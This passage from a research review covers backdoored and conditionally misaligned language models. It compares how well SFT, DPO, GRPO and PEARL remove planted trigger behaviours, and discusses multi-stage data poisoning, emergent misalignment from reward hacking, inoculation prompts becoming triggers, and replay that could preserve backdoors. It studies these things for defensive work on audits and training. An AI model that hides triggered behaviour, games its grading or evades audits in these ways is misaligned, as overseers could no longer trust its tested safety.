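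This is only weak evidence of suppression. Before the cleanup, the same words were prominent even for a harmless internet address that did not set off the backdoor. The researchers had also calibrated the tool on their backdoor and cleanup data, which might make it more likely to pick out those words. A model can represent a trigger without a tendency to act on it, much as Qwen3-8B represented the name Michael before training connected it with German. Showing suppression would require the cleaned model to respond more strongly than a model never taught the backdoor, or to start misbehaving again when the researchers strengthened the trace.

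### Does the training method determine the result?

A set of 2026 experiments produced an unusually clear ranking of methods for removing hidden objectives. The researchers trained models of 3 to 20 billion parameters to pick a planted wrong answer in multiple-choice questions when the prompt contained a cue, which was a snippet of grading code, a piece of metadata or the opinion of a supposed authority. This trigger's activation rate started at or near 100%. They then trained the models to answer correctly despite the cue.

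| Method | Average fall in activation | Range |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 83 percentage points | 63 to 95 |
| Preference training (DPO) | 9 points | 0 to 69 |
| Reinforcement learning | 13 points | 0 to 98 |

DPO failed in eight of nine conditions, lowering activation by an average of 1 point in those eight. Reinforcement learning had inconsistent effects. For one objective in a Llama model, it lowered activation by 82 and 77 points with two random seeds but did not lower it with a third.

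Reinforcement learning fails here because a behavior that never varies gives it nothing to compare. In GRPO, a common form, the model writes a group of g answers to each prompt, and answer i receives a reward r_i. The update gives that answer the weight

A_i = (r_i − average reward) / (standard deviation of rewards)

If every answer in the group follows the cue, every reward equals the average, so there is nothing to reinforce or discourage. Implementations skip such groups or set the weights to zero. Suppose the model ignores the cue with probability p. The chance that all its answers receive the same reward is then

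p^g + (1 − p)^g

With groups of eight and p = 2%, 85% of groups provide no signal. With p = 0.1%, 99% provide none. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) measures the same problem by the expected variance of the rewards in a group, p(1 − p)(g − 1)/g, which is about 0.22 when p = 50% and 0.017 when p = 2%. It also finds that longer SFT makes a model's answers less varied, which leaves later reinforcement learning with less to learn from. In the failed runs on hidden objectives, no group contained a useful contrast at any step. One Qwen model never gave an alternative answer in eight attempts at each of 30 prompts, even with much more random sampling.

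Groups with identical rewards, which provide no training signal, also occur in training without backdoors. *EP-GRPO* (2026) found them in 59% of the steps of an ordinary run on mathematics problems, though many may come from problems the model always gets right. When a model has a hidden behavior, the missing signal lets that behavior survive while training appears to proceed normally.

DPO can fail for a related reason. Its loss depends on how much the correct answer has gained relative to the wrong one since training began, not on which is now more likely. Suppose the model initially gives the correct answer a probability of one in a million, and training raises this to one in a thousand. With the strength setting β at 1, the loss is then about 0.001, so little pressure remains to change the model, even though it still gives the planted answer 99.9% of the time. In the experiments, the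 DPO loss fell steadily while the behavior did not change, and trying 36 combinations of settings didn't help.

SFT, in contrast, trains directly on the correct answer, even when the model assigns it a low probability. But the test favored SFT, because cleanup used the same questions used to teach the behavior, with the cue still present and the answer corrected. A defender who hasn't found the trigger can't do that. On questions held out from the cleanup, including some from another benchmark, the SFT-cleaned models still followed the cue 47% of the time on average.

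The researchers describe the SFT result as erasure because the cleaned models followed cues about as often as models that had never learned the behavior. Successful suppression would produce the same result. A later test supports erasure more strongly, since ordinary SFT on new questions did not revive the behavior and usually weakened it further. The researchers did not compare relearning speeds.

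It is unclear what the cleanup removed from the 20-billion-parameter model. That model followed metadata cues 88.5% of the time before any training on them, and training raised the rate only to 99%. In the one case where DPO succeeded, it lowered the rate to 31%, but later preference training on ordinary answers raised it to 90.5%. Because this is close to the original rate, it looks more like a return to the model's original behavior than a recovery of what the training on cues had added.

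### Making removal last

*Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a companion study, introduces a modified form of reinforcement learning called PEARL. The method builds on evidence that safety training mainly affects the first few words of an answer. It collects bad answers from the misbehaving model, cuts each one off at a random point, and rewards the model for recovering as it continues from there. This lets the model learn from situations that it would rarely reach on its own once it had started to behave well.

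The triggered behavior was again following a cue to a wrong answer. The researchers counted the questions for which a model gave the correct answer without the cue and the planted wrong answer with it.

| | GPT-OSS-20B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Before learning the behavior | 26.1% | 19.8% |
| After learning it | 70.3% | 71.9% |
| After SFT | 5.9% | 3.9% |
| After GRPO | 6.6% | 74.8% |
| After PEARL | 2.0% | 1.6% |

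SFT and PEARL did more than undo the implanted behavior. They pushed both models well below their original rates of following hints, which means the models learned to disregard hints they would previously have followed. An earlier version of the study, *Measuring and Strengthening Behavioral Suppression in Language Models*, then trained the cleaned models on 6,000 unrelated reasoning examples. For GPT-OSS-20B, this raised the rate from 6.0% to 11.5% in the model cleaned with SFT and from 1.7% to 3.8% in the one cleaned with PEARL. Both rates are still far below the original 26.1%, so it is impossible to tell whether the implanted behavior was returning or the model was drifting back to its original susceptibility to hints.

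A second experiment, on a behavior without a trigger, is closer to a proper relearning test because it includes a model that never had the behavior. He et al. trained GPT-OSS-20B on insecure code, which gave it a general tendency to answer harmfully. They then removed the tendency with general safety data and trained the model on the code again. The table shows the share of harmful answers as this retraining increased.

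| Retraining examples | Never taught | SFT | GRPO after brief SFT | PEARL after brief SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5% | 3.7% | 0.8% | 0% |
| 500 | 2.5% | 9.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| 2,000 | 16.3% | 7.4% | 2.3% | 0.1% |
| 6,000 | 20.0% | 17.4% | 4.9% | 0% |
| 18,000 | 29.5% | 15.4% | 10.1% | 0% |

After 500 examples, the SFT-cleaned model had relearned more of the behavior than the never-taught model had learned, which suggests that SFT left some trace of it. After 2,000 examples, the SFT-cleaned model was less harmful than the never-taught model. An auditor could therefore report either suppression or lasting removal, depending on when the test stopped. The PEARL-cleaned model resisted learning the behavior far better than the never-taught model, which is very useful in practice. If PEARL had only erased the behavior, the two models would have matched, so PEARL evidently added resistance.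 Whether the original tendency survives beneath that resistance is unknown, because the never-taught model did not go through the same safety training.

Although PEARL had an advantage in other tests, SFT held up better for the triggered behavior in Qwen3-4B when the researchers retrained the models on many examples of following the cue.

SFT's effect was also narrow. He and colleagues reproduced the code backdoor from *Sleeper Agents* and tested whether removing one behavior also reduced the other. SFT against the multiple-choice cues reduced cheating to 0.8% but left the code backdoor active 86% of the time. GRPO and PEARL, applied to the same cues after a short round of SFT, reduced the backdoor rate to 41.5% and 46.5%, close to the original model's 45.5% rate of writing code that counted as exploitable. This transfer mostly disappeared when the researchers used LoRA. The SFT result fits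 Bouger and colleagues' finding that removing one backdoor does not reliably remove others.

### Contamination at more than one stage

Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) report results in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* that seem to conflict with the ranking above. They used contaminated SFT data to train Llama and Qwen models to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Clean preference training then reduced activation to nearly zero at every model size. Both DPO and PPO, a form of reinforcement learning, had this effect, although on hidden objectives DPO had failed almost everywhere and PPO had been erratic.

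In other runs, the preference data were contaminated too, and the trigger worked well afterwards. Sanderson and colleagues conclude that clean preference training only deactivates the backdoor. But the clean and contaminated stages each started from the same SFT model, rather than one following the other. The comparison therefore shows that contaminated training can maintain or strengthen a behavior that clean training would have stopped, not that the behavior survives clean training and can be revived afterwards.

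One set of runs tests this. After contaminated SFT, the models went through clean DPO and then PPO with contaminated preference data, and the triggered behavior did not return. Without the clean DPO stage, contaminated PPO had brought out the behavior in all but the smallest model. Clean DPO had therefore removed whatever the later contamination was building on, or at least made it inaccessible. This is some evidence for erasure, but not proof. Contaminated PPO taught almost nothing by itself, so it may be too weak to revive a suppressed behavior that more direct retraining would restore.

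The DPO results most likely conflict because some models had learned the behavior more deeply than others. The hidden-objectives models were trained repeatedly on examples that all showed the behavior, until they almost never did anything else. Sanderson and colleagues trained for a single pass, and most of the refusal examples in it were normal. Their models were therefore trained on plenty of refusals and probably still gave refusal a reasonable probability when the trigger was present. Preference training could then strengthen a response the models already gave some of the time.

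Results from GPT-OSS-20B support this. GRPO reduced cue-following from 70.3% to 6.6% in the companion study, but had almost no effect in the hidden-objectives experiments, where the rate started at 98.5%. The starting rate can't be the whole explanation, because GRPO failed in Qwen3-4B from a starting rate of 71.9%. Adding a short round of SFT before GRPO lowered Qwen3-4B's rate to 1.3%, presumably because the model then produced some good answers for GRPO to reinforce, but accuracy on ordinary questions fell.

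The content of the cleanup data may also matter. Sanderson and colleagues' clean preference data concerned harmlessness, so cleanup trained the response that the trigger was supposed to switch off. Whether the defender knew the trigger can't explain why DPO worked in only one of the studies, because it failed when the cleanup data included the trigger and succeeded when they didn't. To separate these explanations, researchers could train one behavior to several activation rates and apply the same clean DPO to each checkpoint.

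Whichever explanation is right, Sanderson and colleagues' results show that an audit can miss a backdoor if it checks the effect of each dataset separately, with everything else clean. In the pipeline that ended with PPO, models looked safe when only the SFT data or only the later preference data was contaminated. When both were contaminated, the larger models had a working backdoor.

Auditors therefore need to test the model after the full training sequence, and test it again whenever a developer adds or replaces a stage. A developer who is unhappy with the preference training may restart from the saved SFT checkpoint with other data, and in these experiments that checkpoint still contained the working trigger. If auditors know or suspect a trigger, they could compare the model with a copy that went through the same stages on trusted data and was never taught the behavior, a comparison most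 of these studies lack. Briefly retraining both models on a harmless stand-in for the behavior would then show whether the audited model learns it suspiciously fast.

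## Can later safety training make a general behavior conditional?

A model can acquire a trigger that nobody planted. It first learns a bad tendency that appears in many situations, and safety training then removes the tendency only from the situations that the training covers. The tendency remains in the other situations, so any prompt that presents one of them acts as a trigger.

Such broad tendencies can come from emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behavior makes it behave badly on unrelated topics. *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2025), a study from Anthropic, examined models that learned to game the grading of their tasks during reinforcement learning and became misaligned more generally. The researchers then applied safety training based on human feedback, using prompts that resembled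 ordinary chats. Dubiński and colleagues report that misalignment fell to zero in chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained in agentic tests, in which the model carries out a task by taking actions. These tests included realistic sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool.

The 70% is a share of the earlier misalignment, not of all responses. If a model had misbehaved in 20% of agentic tests before safety training, it would still misbehave in 14% afterwards. Less of the misalignment remained in other tests. MacDiarmid and colleagues call the result context-dependent misalignment, and Dubiński and colleagues call it conditional misalignment.

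### How a gap in coverage becomes a trigger

If all the safety examples are chats, a model can fit them by reducing misbehavior in general or only in chats. Both solutions fit the data equally well, so gradient descent usually produces some of both.

A small model with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose the strength of misbehavior is

output = g + a·x + b·y

where x is 1 for programming tasks, y is 1 for chats, and both are otherwise 0. The weight g is a general tendency, while a and b apply only to their own kind of task. All three start at zero, and each block of training continues until the model fits it perfectly.

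1. Training on bad programming examples, with a target of 1, raises g and a equally, to 0.5 each. Misbehavior is now 1 on programming tasks and 0.5 in chats, although the training contained no chats. This is a simple version of emergent misalignment.
2. Safety training on chats, with a target of 0, lowers g and b equally, by 0.25 each. Misbehavior in chats is now 0.
3. On programming tasks, misbehavior is still 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75. On tasks that are neither programming nor chats, it is 0.25.

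Training on more chats won't help, because the model already fits them perfectly, so they no longer produce a gradient. Testing on chats won't reveal the problem either. The adversarial training that sharpened trigger recognition in *Sleeper Agents* had a similar gap, since it covered lookalike prompts but not the trigger.

Dubiński and colleagues explain their own results similarly, as a general tendency plus tendencies tied to particular contexts. They add that the behavior that survives safety training isn't narrow, since a prompt that resembles the coding data can still elicit harmful advice and extreme views on other subjects.

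### Safe data mixed in or added afterwards

The earlier comparison between mixing harmless conversations with insecure code and training on them after the code also shows that ordinary tests can miss harmful behavior. The table gives the share of harmful answers with and without a system prompt that resembles the coding data.

| Model | Training | Ordinary prompts | Coding cue |
|---|---|---|---|
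| GPT-4o | Mixture with 20% insecure code | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | Mixture with 90% insecure code | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | Mixture with 20% insecure code | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | Mixture with 90% insecure code | Below 2.1% | 43.3% |
| GPT-4o | Insecure code, then 10,000 conversations | Near zero | 0.41% |

Even when conversations made up a tenth of the mixture, the models looked almost normal on ordinary prompts. Increasing the conversations' share to 80% barely changed GPT-4o's answers to prompts with the cue. The conversations mostly taught the models not to misbehave when the cue was absent.

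Conversations added afterwards lowered both rates, and the harmful answers that remained with the cue came from two of the eight test questions. Other reminders of programming, such as a web-application template or a note that the user was a Python programmer, also raised the rate. Dubiński and colleagues found a similar pattern when they used a different set of harmless data and when they tested another model, DeepSeek-V3.1.

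Safe data can also fail to prevent misbehavior on some topics when it has the same format as the bad data. In another experiment, GPT-4o learned from recipes in which every fish dish contained something poisonous and every other dish was safe. When 20% of the recipes were poisonous, the model gave no harmful answers to the standard questions. But when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were harmful, as were 4.3% of its answers to a question about making quick money in the maritime industry. The training data had no safe fish recipes, so nothing in it discouraged misbehavior when the subject was fish. GPT-4.1 learned a less precise condition and also gave some harmful answers to ordinary questions.

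### Requesting the behavior during training

Inoculation prompting, which the earlier reward-hacking experiment used, deliberately uses conditional learning by requesting the unwanted behavior only during training. If the request already makes the model behave that way, the model assigns a higher probability to the training answers, so training should change its general behavior less.

*Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this by fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinary fine-tuning taught the model both behaviors. When the training prompts told the model to speak Spanish, it later answered unrelated questions in English, often still in capitals. A system prompt that described the assistant as malicious also greatly reduced emergent misalignment from three datasets, though the models still learned the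 narrow behavior in each, such as writing insecure code.

In another paper titled *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained a small Qwen model only on hacks, programming solutions that passed the visible test but failed others. Yet with two of the four inoculation prompts they tried, the model solved more problems correctly after training than before. Instructions unrelated to hacking worked much worse.

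Wichers and colleagues found that prompts which drew out more of the unwanted behavior before training usually gave better protection, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 in four of five cases. In the fifth, no prompt produced any hacking before training, so this measure couldn't identify which prompts would protect best. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that inoculation prompts often fail to draw out harmful behavior, perhaps because the original model refuses. In a test of whether a model agrees with users' mistakes, just replacing "Behave as if" with "Respond as if" made one prompt much less effective.

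In a discussion of *Inoculation prompting*, a contributor to this work said they now think the prompt works by making the model behave worse than the training data, so that training doesn't push it further towards hacking. The original explanation was that a model which hacks on request is still following instructions.

The method has also worked in reinforcement learning. MacDiarmid and colleagues reported that it reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90%, and Anthropic has begun using it to train Claude. In *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining*, a strong inoculation prompt reduced emergent misalignment from about 7% to 0.2% or 0.3% in three 6.9-billion-parameter models.

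However, suppressing a behavior isn't always enough. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* tested models on users' false claims about arithmetic, using a benchmark rebuilt to rule out shortcuts. Inoculated models rarely both corrected the error and gave the right answer.

### The objection that the request becomes a trigger

Inoculation prompting teaches a model to misbehave when instructed to, so the instruction could become a trigger. Tan and colleagues raised this possibility. Telling their inoculated models to write secure code could still produce emergent misalignment, even though this was the opposite of what the models had learned to do.

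Dubiński and colleagues found more such prompts by training GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the malicious-assistant prompt, then testing it with harmless system prompts, including one that called it truth-seeking. The original model and one trained on secure code didn't give misaligned answers under these prompts, but the inoculated model did, so it had learned to react to them in training.

In another experiment, they trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, all to questions with an unusual formatting instruction, along with 3,000 ordinary examples. When they asked the model's name with the same formatting instruction, it said it was Hitler 31% of the time. They then added an inoculation prompt about adopting an unexpected character to the training data. Most of the resulting models rarely or never claimed to be Hitler without a system prompt, but almost always did when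 the system prompt included the inoculation prompt. A system prompt telling them never to adopt unexpected characters also brought the persona back at a substantial rate.

One example is less convincing. A prompt asking the model to be funny when role-playing brought out the persona in some inoculated models, but it also raised the persona's rate from 31% to 69% in models trained without inoculation, so inoculation can't explain the whole effect. The wording also affected how broad the trigger was, since only close paraphrases of another inoculation prompt brought the persona back.

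In *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, Riché and Warncke (2026) question how much of the benefit comes from the request. If a phrase appears in every training prompt but is missing from the test, the model can learn to show the trained behavior only when that phrase is present. To check this, they replaced inoculation prompts with irrelevant statements, such as one about honey never spoiling. These statements also suppressed some of the learned behavior in most of the seven set-ups they examined.

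If the phrase is only a condition, it should suppress wanted behavior too, and fixed inoculation prompts often did suppress it. Replacing the fixed prompt with thousands of paraphrases usually restored the wanted behavior, but often also brought back much of the unwanted behavior. Riché and Warncke ran each experimental condition only once, and in the set-up with Spanish and capitals the irrelevant statements had the opposite effect. They conclude that when inoculation goes well, its effect comes mainly from the meaning of the request, and that simple conditioning can exaggerate the result.

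In an extreme case described in a comment on *Alex Mallen's Shortform*, Alex Cloud found that a random string worked about as well as a meaningful inoculation prompt. With the prompt present, the model was more misaligned than a model trained on the same bad data without one. Clarke and colleagues' reward-hacking mixture shows how normal safe examples can strengthen the link between a prompt and bad behavior.

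The phrase can also be a statement rather than a request. In a small student project, *Alignment fine-tuning induces conditional misalignment*, the software automatically inserted Qwen's default system prompt into all 10,000 harmless training conversations. The trained model gave harmful answers about 5% of the time when the prompt contained the sentence naming it as Qwen, and about 2% of the time without that sentence. The original model gave none with or without it. The result needs replication because the effect came almost entirely from questions the student had written, but it suggests that even safety data can accidentally make a behavior conditional.

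### Replies from the method's developers

Mallen, who worked on the paper by Wichers and colleagues, argues that inoculation should work better in reinforcement learning than in SFT. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers while seeing the inoculation prompt. If a normally well-behaved model tries a hack, it probably does so because of the prompt, so rewarding the hack is likely to strengthen the link between the hack and the prompt. In SFT, the bad answers come from elsewhere, and the prompt may not explain everything wrong with them. For example, a request to hack tests would not explain why an answer also insults the user.

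The same reasoning applies when a model writes answers under a normal prompt and the developer adds the inoculation prompt afterwards. The model hacked without being asked, so training is less likely to connect the hack with the request. This fits a result from MacDiarmid and colleagues, who took recorded attempts, added a prompt permitting hacks, and used the edited attempts for SFT. The model still became misaligned, especially in agentic tests.

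Dubiński and colleagues tested parts of this argument. They asked GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions, then trained it on either its own answers or those of a Qwen model, using the same inoculation prompt in both cases. When the prompt was later present, 11.6% of GPT-4.1's answers to unrelated questions were harmful after training on its own answers, compared with 21.6% after training on Qwen's. Harmless variants of the prompt produced no misalignment in the version trained on its own answers. Training on its own answers also helped with DeepSeek-V3.1, but not with Qwen3-32B.

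Including written reasoning in the training data also helped. In DeepSeek-V3.1, the rate with the inoculation prompt was 18.4% after training on Qwen answers generated without reasoning, and 3.1% when the training data included Qwen's reasoning. This may be because the reasoning contained an explanation that the user wanted a wrong answer. But the rate also fell, to 6.3%, when the researchers deleted the reasoning and kept only the answers that followed it, so the explanation can't account for the whole improvement.

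These results support Mallen's argument, but they come from SFT and show only that the trigger gets weaker. The 75% to 90% reduction in reinforcement learning doesn't settle the question, because MacDiarmid and colleagues measured it without the inoculation prompt. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* is more encouraging because it found that some of the protection remained even with the prompt present.

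Tan and Riché, who helped develop the method, have since changed it to address the objection in a study with Dymkiewicz and colleagues. The new version uses inoculation prompts only for examples that may contain the unwanted behavior, and pairs a small set of examples known to be safe with varied ordinary prompts. When safe examples that made up 5% of the data were repeated until they filled 25% of training, leakage fell about as much as it did with five to ten times as many different safe examples and no repetition.

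Bad examples mistakenly included in the safe set under ordinary prompts clearly increased leakage, while safe examples mistakenly left under the inoculation prompt had little effect on it. Dymkiewicz and colleagues also replaced up to half of the bad answers under the inoculation prompt with safe ones. The unwanted behavior under that prompt fell roughly in proportion, although a substantial amount remained. So adding safe examples can strengthen or weaken a trigger, depending on which prompts accompany them.

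### Does the sequence matter, or only the coverage?

The best evidence that coverage matters comes from the earlier test by Dymkiewicz and colleagues. They varied only the prompts on the safe examples, so training order can't explain the difference in leakage. The evidence that training order matters is harder to interpret, because the GPT-4o runs with conversations mixed in used different data from the runs with conversations added afterwards.

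Tan and colleagues first taught a Qwen model to speak Spanish when its system prompt said it was Bob. Telling the model it was Bob then worked as an inoculation prompt against Spanish, which it had not done before. A matching prompt for a persona that wrote in capitals had a weaker effect. An earlier training stage can therefore determine whether an inoculation prompt works, but they compared training with and without that stage, not two training orders.

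The model with three weights can show how the coverage of the safe data and the order of training might interact. The table shows how strongly the model misbehaves after training on bad programming examples and on safe data that covers either chats alone or both chats and programming. In the last mixture, half the programming examples are safe.

| Safe data cover | Position of safe data | Programming | Chats | Other tasks |
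|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chats | First | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chats | Mixed in | 1 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Chats | Last | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Chats and programming | First | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chats and programming | Mixed in | 0.5 | 0 | 0.17 |
| Chats and programming | Last | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In this example, safe data have no effect when they come first, because the model has no misbehavior to correct yet. When they come last, the misbehavior on programming tasks disappears if the safe data cover those tasks and mostly survives if they don't. Order matters more when coverage is complete, because the bad and safe examples then train opposite behaviors on the same tasks. GPT-4o improved much more with the coding cue than this example predicts for safe chats alone, so the chats must have affected its behavior on code-like prompts in ways that three separate weights can't represent.

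An experiment could fill in the same six rows with a language model. It would use one set of bad programming examples and two equally large sets of safe examples, one with only chats and one with both chats and programming tasks. It would train on the bad set and each safe set in all three orders, with the same number of steps and a constant learning rate. If only coverage mattered, the order would make no difference for a given safe set. The tests should include chats, programming and a task that neither safe set covers, where an unexpected trigger would be easiest to miss.

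Reinforcement learning makes this comparison harder because the model generates its own training examples, and changing the order of the stages changes those examples. Researchers could keep the tasks, the grading and the number of attempts the same, but not the examples. They would also need to record how often each model hacked its tasks, because a model that had safety training first might hack less and so have less misbehavior to generalize from.

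## Does replaying earlier data keep a triggered behavior in place?

Replay means mixing data from an earlier stage of training into a later one. The model then minimizes

L = L_new + ρ·L_old

where L_new is the average loss on the new data, L_old is the average loss on the replayed data, and ρ sets how much the old data count. If a developer simply shuffles the two kinds of data together, replay makes up a share ρ/(1 + ρ) of the examples, so ρ = 0.01 means about 1% and ρ = 1 means half.

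The spacing of replay can matter too. If a developer replays old examples in occasional bursts instead of putting a few in every batch, the behavior can fade between bursts. Suppose each burst restores activation to 100%, and activation then drops 10 percentage points with every tenfold increase in the number of ordinary batches since the burst (the same invented rate as in the earlier pretraining example). Just before the next burst, activation would be 80% with a burst every 100 batches and 70% with one every 1,000. Replaying ten times as often would add only 10 points, and a test right after a burst wouldn't show the difference.

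### Triggered examples, contrast examples or both?

We can use the two-weight example to predict what happens when a developer replays only some of the original data. The strength of the behavior was 3a + b·z, and joint training left the task weight a at 0 and the trigger weight b at 1. Suppose later training includes lookalike prompts with z = 0.2 and a target of 0, in tasks where a has no effect, and these prompts slowly reduce b. The table shows the model's final state after long training with ρ = 0.1 for each kind of replayed example.

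| Replayed examples | Output with trigger | Output without trigger |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Contrast only | 0 | 0 |
| Triggered only | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 0.78 | 0.22 |
| Triggered only, when the new data also include the original task without the trigger | 0.72 | 0.03 |

Replaying only contrast examples doesn't protect the behavior, because they don't constrain b. Replaying only triggered examples keeps activation perfect, but the behavior stops depending on the trigger. The model can fit both the lookalikes and the replayed examples by tying the behavior to the task instead, with a = 1/3 and b = 0. Increasing ρ only makes this happen sooner. Measuring activation alone would not reveal the failure.

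Replaying both kinds of example forces a compromise, which improves as ρ increases. At ρ = 1, the outputs are 0.96 with the trigger and 0.04 without it. The last row shows that new data can sometimes provide the contrast themselves. Nobody seems to have tested these predictions on a language model by replaying the two kinds separately.

### How much replay do ordinary skills need?

Scialom, Chakrabarty and Muresan (2022), in *Fine-tuned Language Models are Continual Learners*, found early evidence that replaying a small amount of old data can preserve a model's earlier abilities. They started with T0, a model trained on 50 language datasets, and taught it new tasks such as writing haiku. Without replay, T0 became much worse at a separate set of test tasks. Replaying 0.25% of the old data nearly prevented this, and 1% prevented it completely, although the replayed data included nothing from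 the test tasks. When they taught T0 eight new tasks in a row with 1% replay, the 3-billion-parameter model finished with 98.0% of the performance that fine-tuning on each task alone would have given, and the 11-billion-parameter model with 99.8%.

Scialom and colleagues kept 1% of the old data for replay, but replay probably made up around a third of the training mixture. A thousand examples from each of 50 datasets is 50,000, alongside about 100,000 for a new task.

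Ibrahim, Thérien and colleagues (2024), in *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models*, varied the share of replayed data. They pretrained a 405-million-parameter model on 300 billion tokens of mostly English text, then on 200 billion tokens that were German except for the replayed text. The model's loss on the original text was 2.17 before the German stage.

| Replay share | Loss on original text | Loss on German |
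|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.56 | 1.11 |
| 1% | 2.83 | 1.12 |
| 5% | 2.57 | 1.12 |
| 10% | 2.46 | 1.13 |
| 25% | 2.33 | 1.16 |
| 50% | 2.24 | 1.22 |

With 1% replay, the model avoided about half the forgetting, and its German was almost as good as without replay. It needed 25% replay to avoid nearly nine tenths of the forgetting. When the second stage was more English web text, the model forgot much less even without replay, and 1% replay prevented two thirds of that forgetting.

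Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, fitted a formula to fine-tuning runs on 12 kinds of text, using models with 41 million to 1.3 billion parameters. After fine-tuning, the loss on pretraining text is approximately

L₀ + A·D^β / ((1 + B·p)·N)^α + E

where L₀ is the loss before fine-tuning, D is the amount of fine-tuning data, N is the model's size and p is the replay share. The other letters are constants that differ between kinds of text. In this formula, replay reduces forgetting as much as making the model 1 + B·p times larger would. For code from GitHub, B is 1,512 and α is 0.61, so 1% replay is equivalent to a model 16 times larger and shrinks the middle term by 82%. For Wikipedia, which is closer to the pretraining text, the same share shrinks it by about half. The constant E remains even with full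 replay, because fine-tuning used a higher learning rate than the end of pretraining.

Too much weight on replayed data can slow new learning. In *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025), which used LoRA, a replay weight of 0.001 cut forgetting more than sevenfold without hurting performance on the new task. A weight of 0.01 almost eliminated forgetting, but the models learned the new task slightly less well.

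These percentages don't carry over directly to triggered behaviors, because any replayed English text helps a model keep its English, but only examples containing the trigger directly help it keep the triggered response. If 0.1% of the old data is triggered and a random sample of that data makes up 1% of the new training mix, only about one in every 100,000 training examples will be triggered. A developer who wants to keep the behavior would have to select triggered examples deliberately.

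The pool of earlier examples available for replay may be small. Bethune and colleagues found that a small pool was enough for short fine-tuning, but in long runs the model saw the same text so often that it began to overfit. If a model overfit to replayed trigger examples in the same way, it would still respond on those prompts but less reliably on new ones, so a test of activation needs prompts from outside the replay pool.

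### Replay that the model writes itself

Developers often lack the original training data, so Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, had models generate text before fine-tuning and replayed that text instead. During fine-tuning, they penalized the model for changing its predictions on the text, measured by KL divergence. This almost eliminated the loss of general knowledge when they taught Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct a hardware description language. Another model's pretraining data worked equally well with the same penalty. But training the model to imitate that data in the ordinary way caused more forgetting than using no replay, possibly because the data was also new to the model.

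Replay can't always prevent forgetting. Marek and colleagues found that a tiny model already trained on 17,000 tokens per parameter couldn't learn more Spanish without losing some English, no matter how they set the penalty.

Replaying a model's own unprompted text is probably a poor way to preserve a rare trigger. *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2024) trained models to give a secret response to secret keys, then sampled 2,000 unprompted texts from each of four of them. The response appeared in one of the 8,000 texts, so replaying them would give a model almost no direct training on its response to the keys. A developer can instead prompt the model with the trigger and save the answers for replay, but this requires knowing the trigger, and someone who inherited the model may not.

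Replaying original data also risks maintaining a backdoor without the developer's knowledge. The *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes fine-tuning a model on new material mixed with some of its original post-training data and with new answers from the unmodified model. If an attacker had hidden triggered examples in the original data, random replay could include some of them. The report doesn't describe such a case, but the same mechanism would preserve both wanted and unwanted behaviors.

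### Replay on a schedule

Some methods replay earlier data at widening intervals, a schedule based on research on human memory. In *FOREVER*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured those intervals by how much the model's weights had changed instead of the number of training steps. They trained Qwen3-0.6B on a sequence of 15 tasks and kept 2% of each task's data for replay.

| Method | Average score after the last task |
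|---|---|
| No replay | 36.0 |
| Old examples mixed in | 65.1 |
| Replay at fixed intervals | 64.5 |
| Widening intervals plus a penalty on weight changes | 69.4 |
| Joint training on all tasks | 77.8 |

Replay accounts for most of the improvement, and mixing in old examples worked about as well as replaying them at fixed intervals. The best schedule used widening intervals but also penalized changes to the weights during replay, so its advantage can't be attributed to the intervals alone. No replay method in the comparison matched joint training.

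When a model trains on documents in a fixed cycle, it can begin to recover a forgotten document before seeing it again, which Yang, Jones and colleagues (2024) call anticipatory recovery. In *Reawakening knowledge*, they fine-tuned Pythia-1B on 100 news articles in the same order five times, taking ten gradient steps on each article before moving to the next. As expected, the loss on the first article rose while the model trained on others. But on the second pass, it peaked around the 60th article and then fell. By the time the model returned to the first article, it had recovered more than half of what it had forgotten.

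They measured it with a recovery score,

(highest loss − loss just before the article returns) / (highest loss − loss just after the article was last trained on)

If the loss on an article was 1.0 just after training on it, rose to 2.0, and then fell to 1.4 before the article returned, the score would be 0.6. Scores rose sharply between models of 160 million and 410 million parameters and were higher still in larger ones. This early drop in loss also appeared in models without pretraining and in image models. It disappeared when the researchers shuffled the articles on each pass.

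The model can do this without any sense of time. Repeated training in a fixed order may make neighboring articles more similar inside the network, so that an update on one also helps with the next. In support of this explanation, training on an article helped with the previous article in the cycle almost as much as with the following one, which wouldn't happen if the model had learned only which article comes next.

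If the effect extends to triggered behaviors, a developer who replayed triggered examples in a fixed cycle could see activation start to rise before the next replay. A test just before replay would miss the lowest point, so testing at several points in the cycle would be safer. However, the experiments measured memory for particular articles, and there seems to be no later test on triggers. *Neural Subspace Reallocation* (2026) also studied tasks that return in a cycle, but it measured how fast a model relearned them once they returned. Its method took about 1 step with a bank of stored LoRA adapters and 13 without it, so the speed came from the stored weights and doesn't show that the model recovered in advance.

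### Safety examples in customer fine-tuning

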